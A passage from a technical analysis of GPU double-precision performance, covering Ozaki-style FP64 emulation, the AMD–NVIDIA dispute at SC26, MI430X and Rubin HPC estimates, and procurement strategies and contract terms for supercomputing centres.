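| 4,096 | 65.5 / 66.2 | 35.2 / 73.8 | 1.1 / 30.8 |
| 16,384 | 69.1 / 123.9 | 35.9 / 131.1 | 1.1 / 63.8 |
| 32,768 | 66.3 / 134.4 | 36.1 / 126.6 | 1.1 / 74.2 |

Emulation made large multiplications about twice as fast on the MI355X and 3.5 times as fast on the B200, but small ones several times slower on both. Doubling a matrix's dimensions multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the splitting and recombining by only four, so this overhead takes up most of the time when matrices are small. Emulation also slowed more at awkward sizes. On the MI355X, going from 4,096 rows to 4,097 could reduce the emulated version's speed by more than 25 percent and the native version's by less than 5 percent.

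The GB300's 67-fold speed-up on the largest matrices mostly reflects its low native speed. The 74 teraflops it reaches are only slightly above Hopper's native peak of 67. They are also only 55 percent of the 135-teraflop ceiling in Matsuoka's model, which suggests that standard Rubin won't get near 473 teraflops with today's software.

The AMD team tested the accuracy of emulation by multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ranging from well-behaved to so sensitive that even FP64 results are unreliable. With enough divisors, the emulated results stayed very close to the native ones across the whole range. They were also identical to the last bit on all three GPUs, whereas native FP64 results differed slightly from one GPU to another. This is an advantage for laboratories that have to reproduce a result on a different machine.

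The emulation did fail a second test. The team took two random 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, multiplied each column of the first by a random power of two, and divided the matching row of the second by the same power. These changes cancel out, so the exact product stays the same. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The emulated answer lost accuracy as the range of powers widened, and was badly wrong once they ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34.

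This happens because all the numbers in a row share one scale. If a row contains both huge and tiny numbers, the tiny ones lose most of their digits. Few programs would mix numbers that differ by a factor of 2^68 (about 3 × 10^20) in one matrix, but a chemistry code with both abundant and trace substances could cover enough of that range to lose some accuracy. Świrydowicz and colleagues report that Abdelfattah and colleagues, mostly academic specialists in numerical methods, similarly found in 2025 that badly scaled inputs either reduce accuracy or require extra multiplications.

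AMD didn't test NVIDIA's answer to this problem. Schwarz and colleagues at NVIDIA published a method in 2025 that checks the inputs and then chooses how many slices to use. A library can also switch to native FP64 when the range is too wide, provided the chip has enough native FP64 throughput to make that acceptably fast.

With 16 divisors, GEMMul8 needs about three times as much memory as the FP64 matrices alone. The two inputs and the result take 24 bytes per position in FP64, and GEMMul8 also stores 16 one-byte slices of each, which adds 48 bytes. For matrices with 40,960 rows and columns, Świrydowicz and colleagues found that memory use rose from 37.5 gigabytes to about 120. On standard Rubin's 288 gigabytes, the largest square matrices that fit would shrink from about 110,000 rows to about 63,000.

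But a program could avoid the tripling by dividing a large multiplication into blocks and reusing the same workspace for each, or by creating the slices inside the chip and never writing them to memory. The tripling also applies only to the matrices in the multiplication, which may be a small part of a program's data.

### The dispute at SC26

At the conference, AMD's two main claims against emulation were that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10 percent of HPC workloads and that they triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26*). The argument had been going on since at least June, when TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026) quoted Joseph George, who runs AMD's AI and supercomputing business, as saying that the company would not give up FP64 in the near future. George was responding to Matsuoka's paper, or at least to the debate it started.

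Both of AMD's numbers match the study by Świrydowicz and colleagues, who measured 47 configurations of eleven applications and benchmarks. They found that ten of the eleven don't spend most of their time on dense FP64 multiplication. The exception is presumably Linpack. AMD's "less than 10%" probably comes from that one in eleven, which is 9 percent.

That is a weak basis for a claim about all of HPC. The study counts each program equally, however much supercomputer time people spend on it, and one of the eleven is just a test of memory bandwidth. The list also has no code from quantum chemistry or electronic structure, the fields where NVIDIA says dense multiplication takes most of the time. A centre that mainly serves materials scientists could easily have a share well above 10 percent, while the share at one that runs climate and fluid models could be close to zero.

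AMD's broader point is stronger. The 47 configurations contain 131 separate kernels, the routines that run on the GPU. Most of them wait for memory on AMD's current GPU. Standard Rubin has much more bandwidth but less FP64 speed, and the team estimates that about 50 of the kernels would wait for FP64 arithmetic there instead. That number is probably slightly too high, because the estimate uses Rubin's old bandwidth figure of 22 terabytes per second. DGEMM emulation can't help those kernels if they do something other than large matrix multiplication.

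By the same estimate, about 100 of the 131 would have to wait for FP64 on the MI455X, AMD's AI chip, which has only 5 teraflops. So both companies have cut FP64 in their AI products, AMD more than NVIDIA. But AMD also has a chip for people who need FP64, and NVIDIA had none on its roadmap until Rubin HPC.

NVIDIA's argument is based on economics and memory bandwidth. AI customers pay for the tensor cores anyway, so using them for FP64 takes almost no extra silicon. In October 2025, NVIDIA added Ozaki-style emulation to cuBLAS, its standard matrix library, which lets many programs use it with little rewriting. For memory-bound codes, bandwidth matters more than FP64 circuits. In its June datasheet, NVIDIA projects that four standard Rubin GPUs will run two fluid codes and two seismic codes 3 to 4 times as fast as four GH200s, even though the Rubin GPUs' native FP64 is no faster.

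These projections are plausible, given the nearly fivefold increase in bandwidth. But at the assumed 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU and 700 per GH200, the gain per watt is only 1.2 to 1.6 times. The two seismic codes are also weak evidence of FP64 performance, since such codes normally use FP32.

Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, makes a more ambitious case than NVIDIA does, arguing in a paper that FP8 tensor cores could do most of the matrix work in scientific computing, including stencils and other operations limited by memory speed. If a program formed the slices inside the chip, it could do the extra arithmetic while waiting for data from memory. RIKEN is developing its next flagship supercomputer with NVIDIA, though Matsuoka has no stake in NVIDIA's sales. The speeds in the paper are mostly projections from a model.

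Three NVIDIA engineers who reviewed the paper found that the model left out the work of converting each FP64 input into slices, which runs on the GPU's ordinary cores. The conversion adds little work in a large dense multiplication, where the GPU reuses each converted number thousands of times, but in a sparse multiplication the GPU may use the number only once. Matsuoka accepted the correction and moved sparse matrix–vector multiplication back to native FP64, at least until someone finds a conversion that takes less work.

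Matsuoka also accepts most of the case against emulation for three-dimensional FFTs. On a B300, a transform with 1,024 points in each direction would take 63 to 87 milliseconds with emulation, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. Emulation would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native FP64.

So the two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. The table sorts the main kinds of work by what emulation offers today.

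| Kind of work | Typical codes | Benefit from emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Large dense matrices | Electronic structure, Linpack | Large, if the inputs are well scaled |
| Small dense matrices | Some finite-element codes | None on chips with decent native FP64 |
| Vector arithmetic | Particle forces, chemical reaction rates | None through DGEMM |
| Sparse matrices and reductions | Fluid flow, structural engineering | None, but memory usually limits these codes anyway |

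A lack of native FP64 slows the codes in the third row most, because they can have a lot of arithmetic but no matrix multiplication for the tensor cores to run. Even for codes in the first row, emulation can speed up the whole program only modestly. If a code spends 30 percent of its time on large multiplications and emulation makes them 3.65 times as fast (the B200's result for matrices with 16,384 rows), the whole program runs only 1.28 times as fast.

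AMD is right that emulation can't replace native FP64 in general, and NVIDIA's own engineers seem to agree. It's harder to say how much native FP64 a balanced chip needs, and neither company has published measurements that settle it. Nearly all the evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. The most useful missing study would run a dozen widely used applications with and without emulation, and weight each by its share of supercomputer time.

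### AMD's MI430X

AMD was promoting the Instinct MI430X, the most obvious competitor to Rubin HPC. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) lists its main specifications as 288 teraflops of native FP64, 432 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and up to 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth. *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD aims to start shipping the chip in early 2027.

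AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises the MI430X as having up to 8.7 times the FP64 performance of standard Rubin, with 50 percent more memory and 6 percent more bandwidth. The FP64 figure compares native speeds, 288 teraflops against 33. The MI430X would be only 1.44 times as fast as Rubin at its emulated speed of 200 teraflops, and that comparison applies only to large matrix multiplication. The bandwidth figure is out of date, and AMD's lead grows to 21 percent with NVIDIA's revised figure of 19.2 terabytes per second.

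AMD's figure has changed too, from a projected "more than 200 TFLOPs" in May (AMD, 2026) to 288. Digital Citizen describes the earlier number as vector speed, but it isn't clear whether the newer one also applies to vector work. On the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, AMD's peak for FP64 matrix work is twice its peak for vector work. If 288 is the MI430X's matrix peak and the same ratio holds, its vector peak would be 144 teraflops.

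In AMD's proposed node, four MI430X GPUs share one CPU, and each GPU connects directly to the other three. A GPU can send 384 gigabytes per second in total, about a quarter of what NVLink 6 gives standard Rubin in each direction. That is enough for many simulations. In the earlier example of a cube with 2,000 grid points per side, each GPU would send 16 megabytes to each of two neighbours. If the GPU splits its bandwidth evenly among the three links, this would take 125 microseconds, or 9 percent of the time it spends on memory traffic.

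AMD projects that the MI430X will be 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A on four benchmarks. According to Peddie, AMD measured the MI300A but based the MI430X results on engineering models and preliminary targets. The projections still look realistic. The projected Linpack result is 190 teraflops, about 66 percent of the peak, and the projected memory benchmark result is about 86 percent of the specified bandwidth.

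### Two estimates for Rubin HPC

NVIDIA's disclosures don't determine Rubin HPC's FP64 speed, but they allow two reasonable guesses. Both are calculations from assumptions, and NVIDIA has confirmed neither.

The lower estimate assumes that NVIDIA keeps standard Rubin's SM, with its 32 FP64 multiply-adds per cycle, and uses the 391 SMs that 50,000 cores would require. At the same clock speed, that gives:

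33 teraflops × 391 / 224 = 58 teraflops, or roughly 60

The higher estimate assumes that FP64 runs at half the speed of FP32, as it does on Hopper and the B200. With a clock of 2.3 gigahertz, the result is:

50,000 × 2 × 2.3 billion / 2 = 115 teraflops

The slogan "3x Blackwell" fits the higher estimate, since three times the B200's FP64 speed is 111 to 120 teraflops. At 60 teraflops, Rubin HPC would be only about 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in FP64. But NVIDIA may have meant FP32 or a particular application, so the slogan is only weak evidence. Doubling the FP64 units in each SM would also take up chip area, which is already tight with so many cores.

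Figures well outside this range are possible. If NVIDIA cut FP64 as deeply as in the B300, Rubin HPC would have less than 4 teraflops, which would make little sense for a simulation chip. If it brought back Hopper's FP64 tensor cores, which doubled the vector rate, dense matrix work could reach 230 teraflops. NVIDIA would have had an obvious reason to announce a figure that high in the week AMD was advertising 288, so its silence is slight evidence against it. However, NVIDIA may have given no figure because the design isn't final.

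The next table uses the roofline limit to compare both estimates with the MI430X for three kinds of code. We assume that Rubin HPC's memory bandwidth is between 19.2 terabytes per second, the same as standard Rubin's, and 33.5, which would be proportional to the core count. All speeds are upper limits in teraflops.

| Code | Operations per byte | MI430X | Rubin HPC at 60 | Rubin HPC at 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
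| Sparse matrix–vector multiplication | 0.17 | 3.9 | 3.2 to 5.6 | 3.2 to 5.6 |
| Moderate arithmetic | 5 | 117 | 60 | 96 to 115 |
| Dense matrices, native FP64 | Hundreds | 288 | 60 | 115 |

The missing FP64 figure makes no difference for a memory-bound code, because bandwidth determines which GPU is faster. Rubin HPC would be about 18 percent slower than the MI430X with standard Rubin's memory, and 44 percent faster with 33.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth. For a laboratory that runs this kind of code, the undisclosed memory is a bigger concern.

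The MI430X would be much faster than Rubin HPC on dense code in native FP64. If both chips reached the same share of their peak, a job that takes 10 hours on the MI430X would take 48 hours on Rubin HPC at 60 teraflops and 25 hours at 115. Emulation could reverse this. Scaling standard Rubin's 200 emulated teraflops to Rubin HPC's 391 SMs gives about 350 teraflops, enough to beat the MI430X on large, well-scaled matrices. That assumes Rubin HPC has as many tensor cores per SM as standard Rubin.

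The middle row is where the two estimates matter most. At 60 teraflops, Rubin HPC would run such a code at about half the speed of the MI430X, and extra memory bandwidth wouldn't help. At 115 the two chips would be nearly level. Many of these codes do vector arithmetic, so emulation wouldn't rescue the slower version. (If the MI430X's vector speed turned out to be 144 teraflops, the table's 117 would still hold, because memory sets that limit.)

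When NVIDIA publishes a double-precision figure, it should report native vector, native matrix and emulated matrix speeds separately. A chip advertised at "350 teraflops of FP64" could have 60 teraflops of native arithmetic. To judge the emulated speed, a buyer also needs to know the matrix size, the number of slices or divisors, and whether the time includes converting the inputs.

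## How to plan around a chip due in 2028

Supercomputing centres usually order machines a year or more before they can switch them on, so some will have to decide about Rubin HPC before NVIDIA publishes the chip's memory bandwidth, FP64 speed or price.

### What the date commits NVIDIA to

NVIDIA expects Rubin HPC to be available in 2028. It hasn't given a quarter, a production volume or a price, or named a customer. "Available" could mean general sale or a first delivery to one national laboratory.

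Buyers also can't hold NVIDIA to an announcement. In its June release on Vera Rubin supercomputers, NVIDIA describes expected availability as a forward-looking statement and warns that it may change features, prices and specifications without notice. Most listed companies use similar wording, so it isn't a sign of trouble.

Standard Rubin's rollout gives some idea of how long it takes to get from a finished chip to a working machine. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the Vera Rubin chips were in full production. Eight months later, Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) described the first NVL72 racks as just reaching the big cloud companies. A centre then has to install and test its machine. If manufacturers can sell Rubin HPC systems from the middle of 2028, researchers might start using them around January 2029.

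### Rubin HPC among its rivals

The table puts Rubin HPC beside the other chips a centre might consider, or might hear about from a salesperson.

| Chip | Maker's date | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Rubin | 2026 | On sale, with lower bandwidth than first announced |
| Rubin CPX | End of 2026 | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| AMD MI430X | Early 2027 | None |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Its Kyber rack has reportedly slipped to 2028 |
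| Feynman | 2028 | None |
| Rubin HPC | 2028 | None |

Feynman is the generation after Rubin, and Jon Peddie Research's *Vera Rubin and Richard Feynman* gives its date as 2028. NVIDIA may sell Rubin HPC alongside this newer AI chip. If Feynman has much more memory bandwidth, it could run memory-bound simulations faster than Rubin HPC, which is designed for them. NVIDIA has published too little about either chip to tell, but a buyer should ask for any comparison to include both.

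A centre needs both a chip and its rack, and the trouble with Rubin Ultra suggests that the two can arrive at different times. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis as saying that NVIDIA had delayed the Kyber rack and dropped a substitute called NVL72×2. According to Tom's Hardware, customers had objected to the substitute. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's denial referred to its "chip roadmap", which could be intact even if the rack is late.

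Memory is another risk. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported in August that NVIDIA was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with far less memory because of the HBM shortage. Rubin HPC will probably compete for the same supply. HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) says the chip has eight sites for HBM stacks, as standard Rubin does. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. If it is right, any extra bandwidth would have to come from faster stacks. (HardverFokusz also describes the same four-GPU node as ServerNews, so that layout no longer depends on one outlet.)

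Guyot (2026), in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* on the French site Clubic, concludes that AMD already has a lead because the MI430X should arrive in 2027, before NVIDIA's chip in 2028. That is fair on dates and native FP64, but nobody can buy an MI430X yet either, and AMD's application speeds are projections.

ServerNews describes Rubin HPC as a return to traditional HPC after years in which NVIDIA focused on AI and relied on emulation for FP64. "Return" fits the change in chip design but is a little strong, because NVIDIA never stopped selling to supercomputing centres. ServerNews also warns that a lot could change before 2028, and gives Rubin CPX as an example.

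### What happened to Rubin CPX

NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX GPU for the first stage of running a language model, in which the model reads the whole prompt before generating its answer one token at a time. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating, so the design used 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, according to the technical notes in *Rubin CPX*. In September 2025, NVIDIA said it expected the chip to be available "at the end of 2026", 15 months later.

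Rubin CPX was on the roadmap for six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that CPX was missing from the slides at NVIDIA's GTC conference in March. The slides instead featured the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for generating answers quickly. NVIDIA had recently licensed the technology from the start-up Groq in a $20 billion deal.

Ian Buck, who had presented CPX in September and later promoted Rubin HPC, confirmed the change to reporters, saying "We've pulled CPX" (transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026*, 2026). He called it "still a good idea", but said NVIDIA wanted to concentrate on the LPU that year and ordinary GPUs could handle the reading stage well enough for now.

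Reports since then conflict. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* says a similar chip may appear with Feynman. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, from around the start of September, reported that CPX would come in early 2027 after all, with HBM4. In November, HardverFokusz wrote that NVIDIA had confirmed the cancellation, but it is a small site and doesn't quote the company. Whichever report is right, NVIDIA won't ship the chip it described in 2025 on the date it gave.

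NVIDIA found what it thought was a better use of its engineers than CPX, and nothing in Buck's explanation suggests that the chip failed technically. NVIDIA could make the same choice about Rubin HPC, because simulation is a much smaller market than AI and standard Rubin can already run the same programs, just as ordinary GPUs could do the work of CPX. However, CPX lost its place to another product for the same customers, and NVIDIA has announced no other chip that would replace Rubin HPC. AMD's push into FP64 also gives NVIDIA a reason to continue.

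Cancellation therefore seems unlikely, but a centre should still allow for it in its plans. A delay or a change in specification is much more likely. The risk of cancellation would fall if a national laboratory signed a contract for the chip, because NVIDIA would then lose money and an important customer by dropping it.

Tom's Hardware pointed out that some of NVIDIA's customers may have adapted their software for CPX before its withdrawal. Any rewriting that helps only on Rubin HPC can sensibly wait until NVIDIA has at least published the programming tools. Work that reduces memory traffic on every GPU is safe to start now.

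### How far ahead centres order

Los Alamos National Laboratory has chosen Vera Rubin for three machines. TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin* lists 2,160 Rubin GPUs for Mission, 1,298 for Vision and 576 for Veritas. NVIDIA announced Veritas on 22 June 2026, more than three months before the quarter in which it expected manufacturers to have NVL4 systems for sale.

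Longer lead times are common. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany had announced by June 2025 that its Blue Lion machine would use Vera Rubin, and NVIDIA says Blue Lion will come online in 2027. That is 19 to 30 months after June 2025, and the centre must have negotiated the contract before the announcement.

With the same lead time, a centre that wants a Rubin HPC machine running in January 2029 would have to announce its choice between July 2026 and June 2027. NVIDIA might not have published full specifications by then. A university buying a few nodes can order much later, because manufacturers can often deliver a small standard system within months.

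Veritas also shows that published specifications don't remove the risk. When NVIDIA announced the machine, it listed standard Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, or 12.7 petabytes per second across 576 GPUs. At the revised 19.2 terabytes per second, the total is 11.1 petabytes per second, and making up the difference would take 84 more GPUs. Los Alamos may have protected itself in its contract, but the terms aren't public.

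### Four ways to buy

Standard Rubin is the safest choice for a centre that needs a machine soon. Its specifications are now based on volume production, existing CUDA programs should run with little change, and its memory bandwidth is high enough for most memory-bound codes. Its main drawback is that it delivers only 33 teraflops of native FP64. A centre that buys it in 2027 may also have no money left for Rubin HPC when it appears.

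AMD's MI430X is the obvious alternative for codes that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic, and it has more memory than standard Rubin. But a centre with years of CUDA software would have to port it to ROCm, AMD's platform for programming GPUs.

The work needed to move a program varies a lot. ROCm includes HIP, a programming interface so similar to CUDA that tools can convert much of the code automatically. Many widely used programs, such as the molecular dynamics codes GROMACS and LAMMPS, already run on AMD GPUs. Programs written in CUDA Fortran or built around a library that only NVIDIA offers, such as cuDSS, are harder to move. After an automatic conversion, somebody still has to check the results and tune the slow parts.

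Suppose the work takes two programmers one year and costs $400,000 (an invented figure). That is 2 percent of the price of a $20 million machine but 20 percent of the price of a $2 million one. A large centre can absorb the cost more easily, unless it has hundreds of users who each maintain their own code. Once the work is done, a centre whose programs run on both platforms can bargain with both companies, and it would have an alternative if NVIDIA cancelled Rubin HPC.

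Waiting for Rubin HPC makes most sense for a centre whose present machine still works well and whose codes would benefit from more CUDA cores or better handling of scattered data. Waiting lets the centre see measured performance before it pays. But its researchers do less science while they wait, its old machine becomes more expensive to maintain, and the first chips in 2028 may go to larger customers. A centre that tells everyone it is waiting for one chip also has little leverage over the price.

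Buying in phases means installing part of the machine now and reserving money for the rest. The centre gets some computing early and can choose the second part after NVIDIA and AMD have published more details. The disadvantages are smaller discounts and two kinds of hardware to support. The building also needs spare power and cooling for equipment whose requirements nobody knows yet. Some funders require a centre to spend its grant within a year or two, which rules this option out.

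Buying in phases is probably the best choice for most centres that need more capacity before 2029. Centres with a large, proven need for native FP64 are the exception and should test the MI430X first.

### A break-even example

Suppose a centre needs as much computing as possible by the end of 2032. A machine that starts in January 2027 will run for six years, and one that starts in January 2029 will run for four. If both cost the same, the later machine has to do 1.5 times as much work per year (6 / 4) to match the earlier one's total.

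A delay raises the requirement quickly.

| Later machine starts | Years of use | Work per year needed to match the early machine |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 5 | 1.2 times |
| January 2029 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| July 2029 | 3.5 | 1.7 times |
| January 2030 | 3 | 2 times |

The comparison is per dollar, so price matters as much as speed. Rubin HPC has at least 1.74 times as many CUDA cores as standard Rubin. If speed rises in proportion and the price per GPU is the same, the later machine is the better choice unless it starts more than about six and a half months late. If each GPU costs 25 percent more, the speed advantage per dollar falls to 1.39 times, and the earlier machine is the better choice even if the later one starts on time.

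The result also depends on the code. If Rubin HPC has no more memory bandwidth than standard Rubin, a centre with memory-bound programs would lose a third of its computing by waiting. A program that does 5 FP64 operations per byte would run about 1.8 times as fast at the lower estimate of 60 teraflops, and 2.9 to 3.5 times as fast at the higher estimate of 115. At the higher estimate, the centre would get more computing by waiting, even if the chip were a year late.

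The same method works for the MI430X. If a machine built from it starts in January 2028, it needs to do 1.2 times as much work per year as standard Rubin to match its total output. At equal prices per GPU, its 21 percent bandwidth advantage would make it almost exactly level on memory-bound codes. On the program with 5 operations per byte, it would be about 3.5 times as fast as standard Rubin, and by the end of 2032 it would have done more work than a Rubin HPC machine with 115 teraflops per GPU that started a year later.

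Splitting the budget reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss. The next table shows the total work done by the end of 2032, assuming equal prices per GPU. One unit is the work done in a year by standard Rubin GPUs bought with the full budget.

| What happens | All standard Rubin in 2027 | Half now, half Rubin HPC | All Rubin HPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin HPC is 1.74 times as fast and starts in January 2029 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
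| Same speed, but it starts a year late | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| It starts on time but is no faster on the centre's codes | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The middle column understates the value of buying in phases because it assumes that the centre buys Rubin HPC whatever happens. The centre could look at the specifications in 2028 and spend the second half of its budget on something else.

Several things left out of the example would change the numbers:

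- A centre that waits can keep its old machine running. If the old one is a quarter as fast as the early replacement, the requirement falls from 1.5 to about 1.4. But Blue Lion should be about 30 times as fast as the machine it replaces, according to NVIDIA, and an old machine that slow makes almost no difference.
- The later machine uses electricity for only four years. If a year's electricity costs 5 percent of the purchase price and comes out of the same budget, the requirement again falls to about 1.4.
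- Earlier results are usually worth more. If the centre values work 5 percent less for each year it has to wait, the requirement rises to about 1.6.
- The later machine would be only four years old at the end of 2032. The fixed end date suits a project whose funding stops then, but it is harsh on the later machine if the centre would go on using it.

A January 2027 start is also realistic only for a centre that has already ordered its machine. If the early machine can't start until July 2027, it runs for five and a half years, and the later machine has to do 1.4 times as much work per year.

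### Questions to ask and terms to sign

A large centre usually signs its contract with the manufacturer that builds the machine. HPE is building the Los Alamos systems, for example, and Dell is building Doudna for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The promises in the contract therefore have to bind the manufacturer, whatever NVIDIA does with its roadmap. For an unreleased chip, the most useful terms are these:

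- Speed on the centre's own codes. The contract should list five or ten programs with their input data and a maximum running time for each. The centre pays the full price only if the installed machine meets them.
- Sustained memory bandwidth, measured on the delivered system. The same GPU can have different memory in different products. Nexithon reports that NVIDIA's eight-GPU NVL8 system lost 26 percent of its bandwidth in the revision, twice the cut for a single Rubin GPU, along with 300 gigabytes of capacity.
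- FP64 speed for vector work, native matrix work and emulated matrix work, each with its own minimum.
- Power, measured while the centre's programs run, with a maximum for the whole machine. A limit per GPU leaves out the CPUs, network and pumps.
- A delivery date with a payment for each month of delay. A $20 million machine that should run for four years provides about $417,000 worth of use a month, or 2 percent of its price. Manufacturers will probably resist paying that much and ask for a cap, but it is a reasonable place to start.
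- A remedy for changed hardware. If bandwidth comes in 13 percent low, the manufacturer could supply 15 percent more GPUs. A centre with no spare power couldn't run them, so it should be able to choose a lower price instead.
- A right to cancel and recover any deposit if NVIDIA withdraws the chip or the delay passes a fixed limit. The centre should also have the right to refuse a substitute, or to take one at a price agreed in advance.

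Sellers charge for risk, so a centre that insists on every term may pay more or receive fewer offers. The application tests are the terms most worth keeping because they protect the centre against low bandwidth, weak FP64 and poor software at once. They also work even if the manufacturer can't yet say how many dies or memory stacks the chip will have.

Before signing, the centre should also ask which quarter of 2028 the manufacturer is planning for, how many GPUs NVIDIA has promised it, and whether another customer is ahead in the queue. If the manufacturer can't answer, it is probably too early to commit the whole budget.
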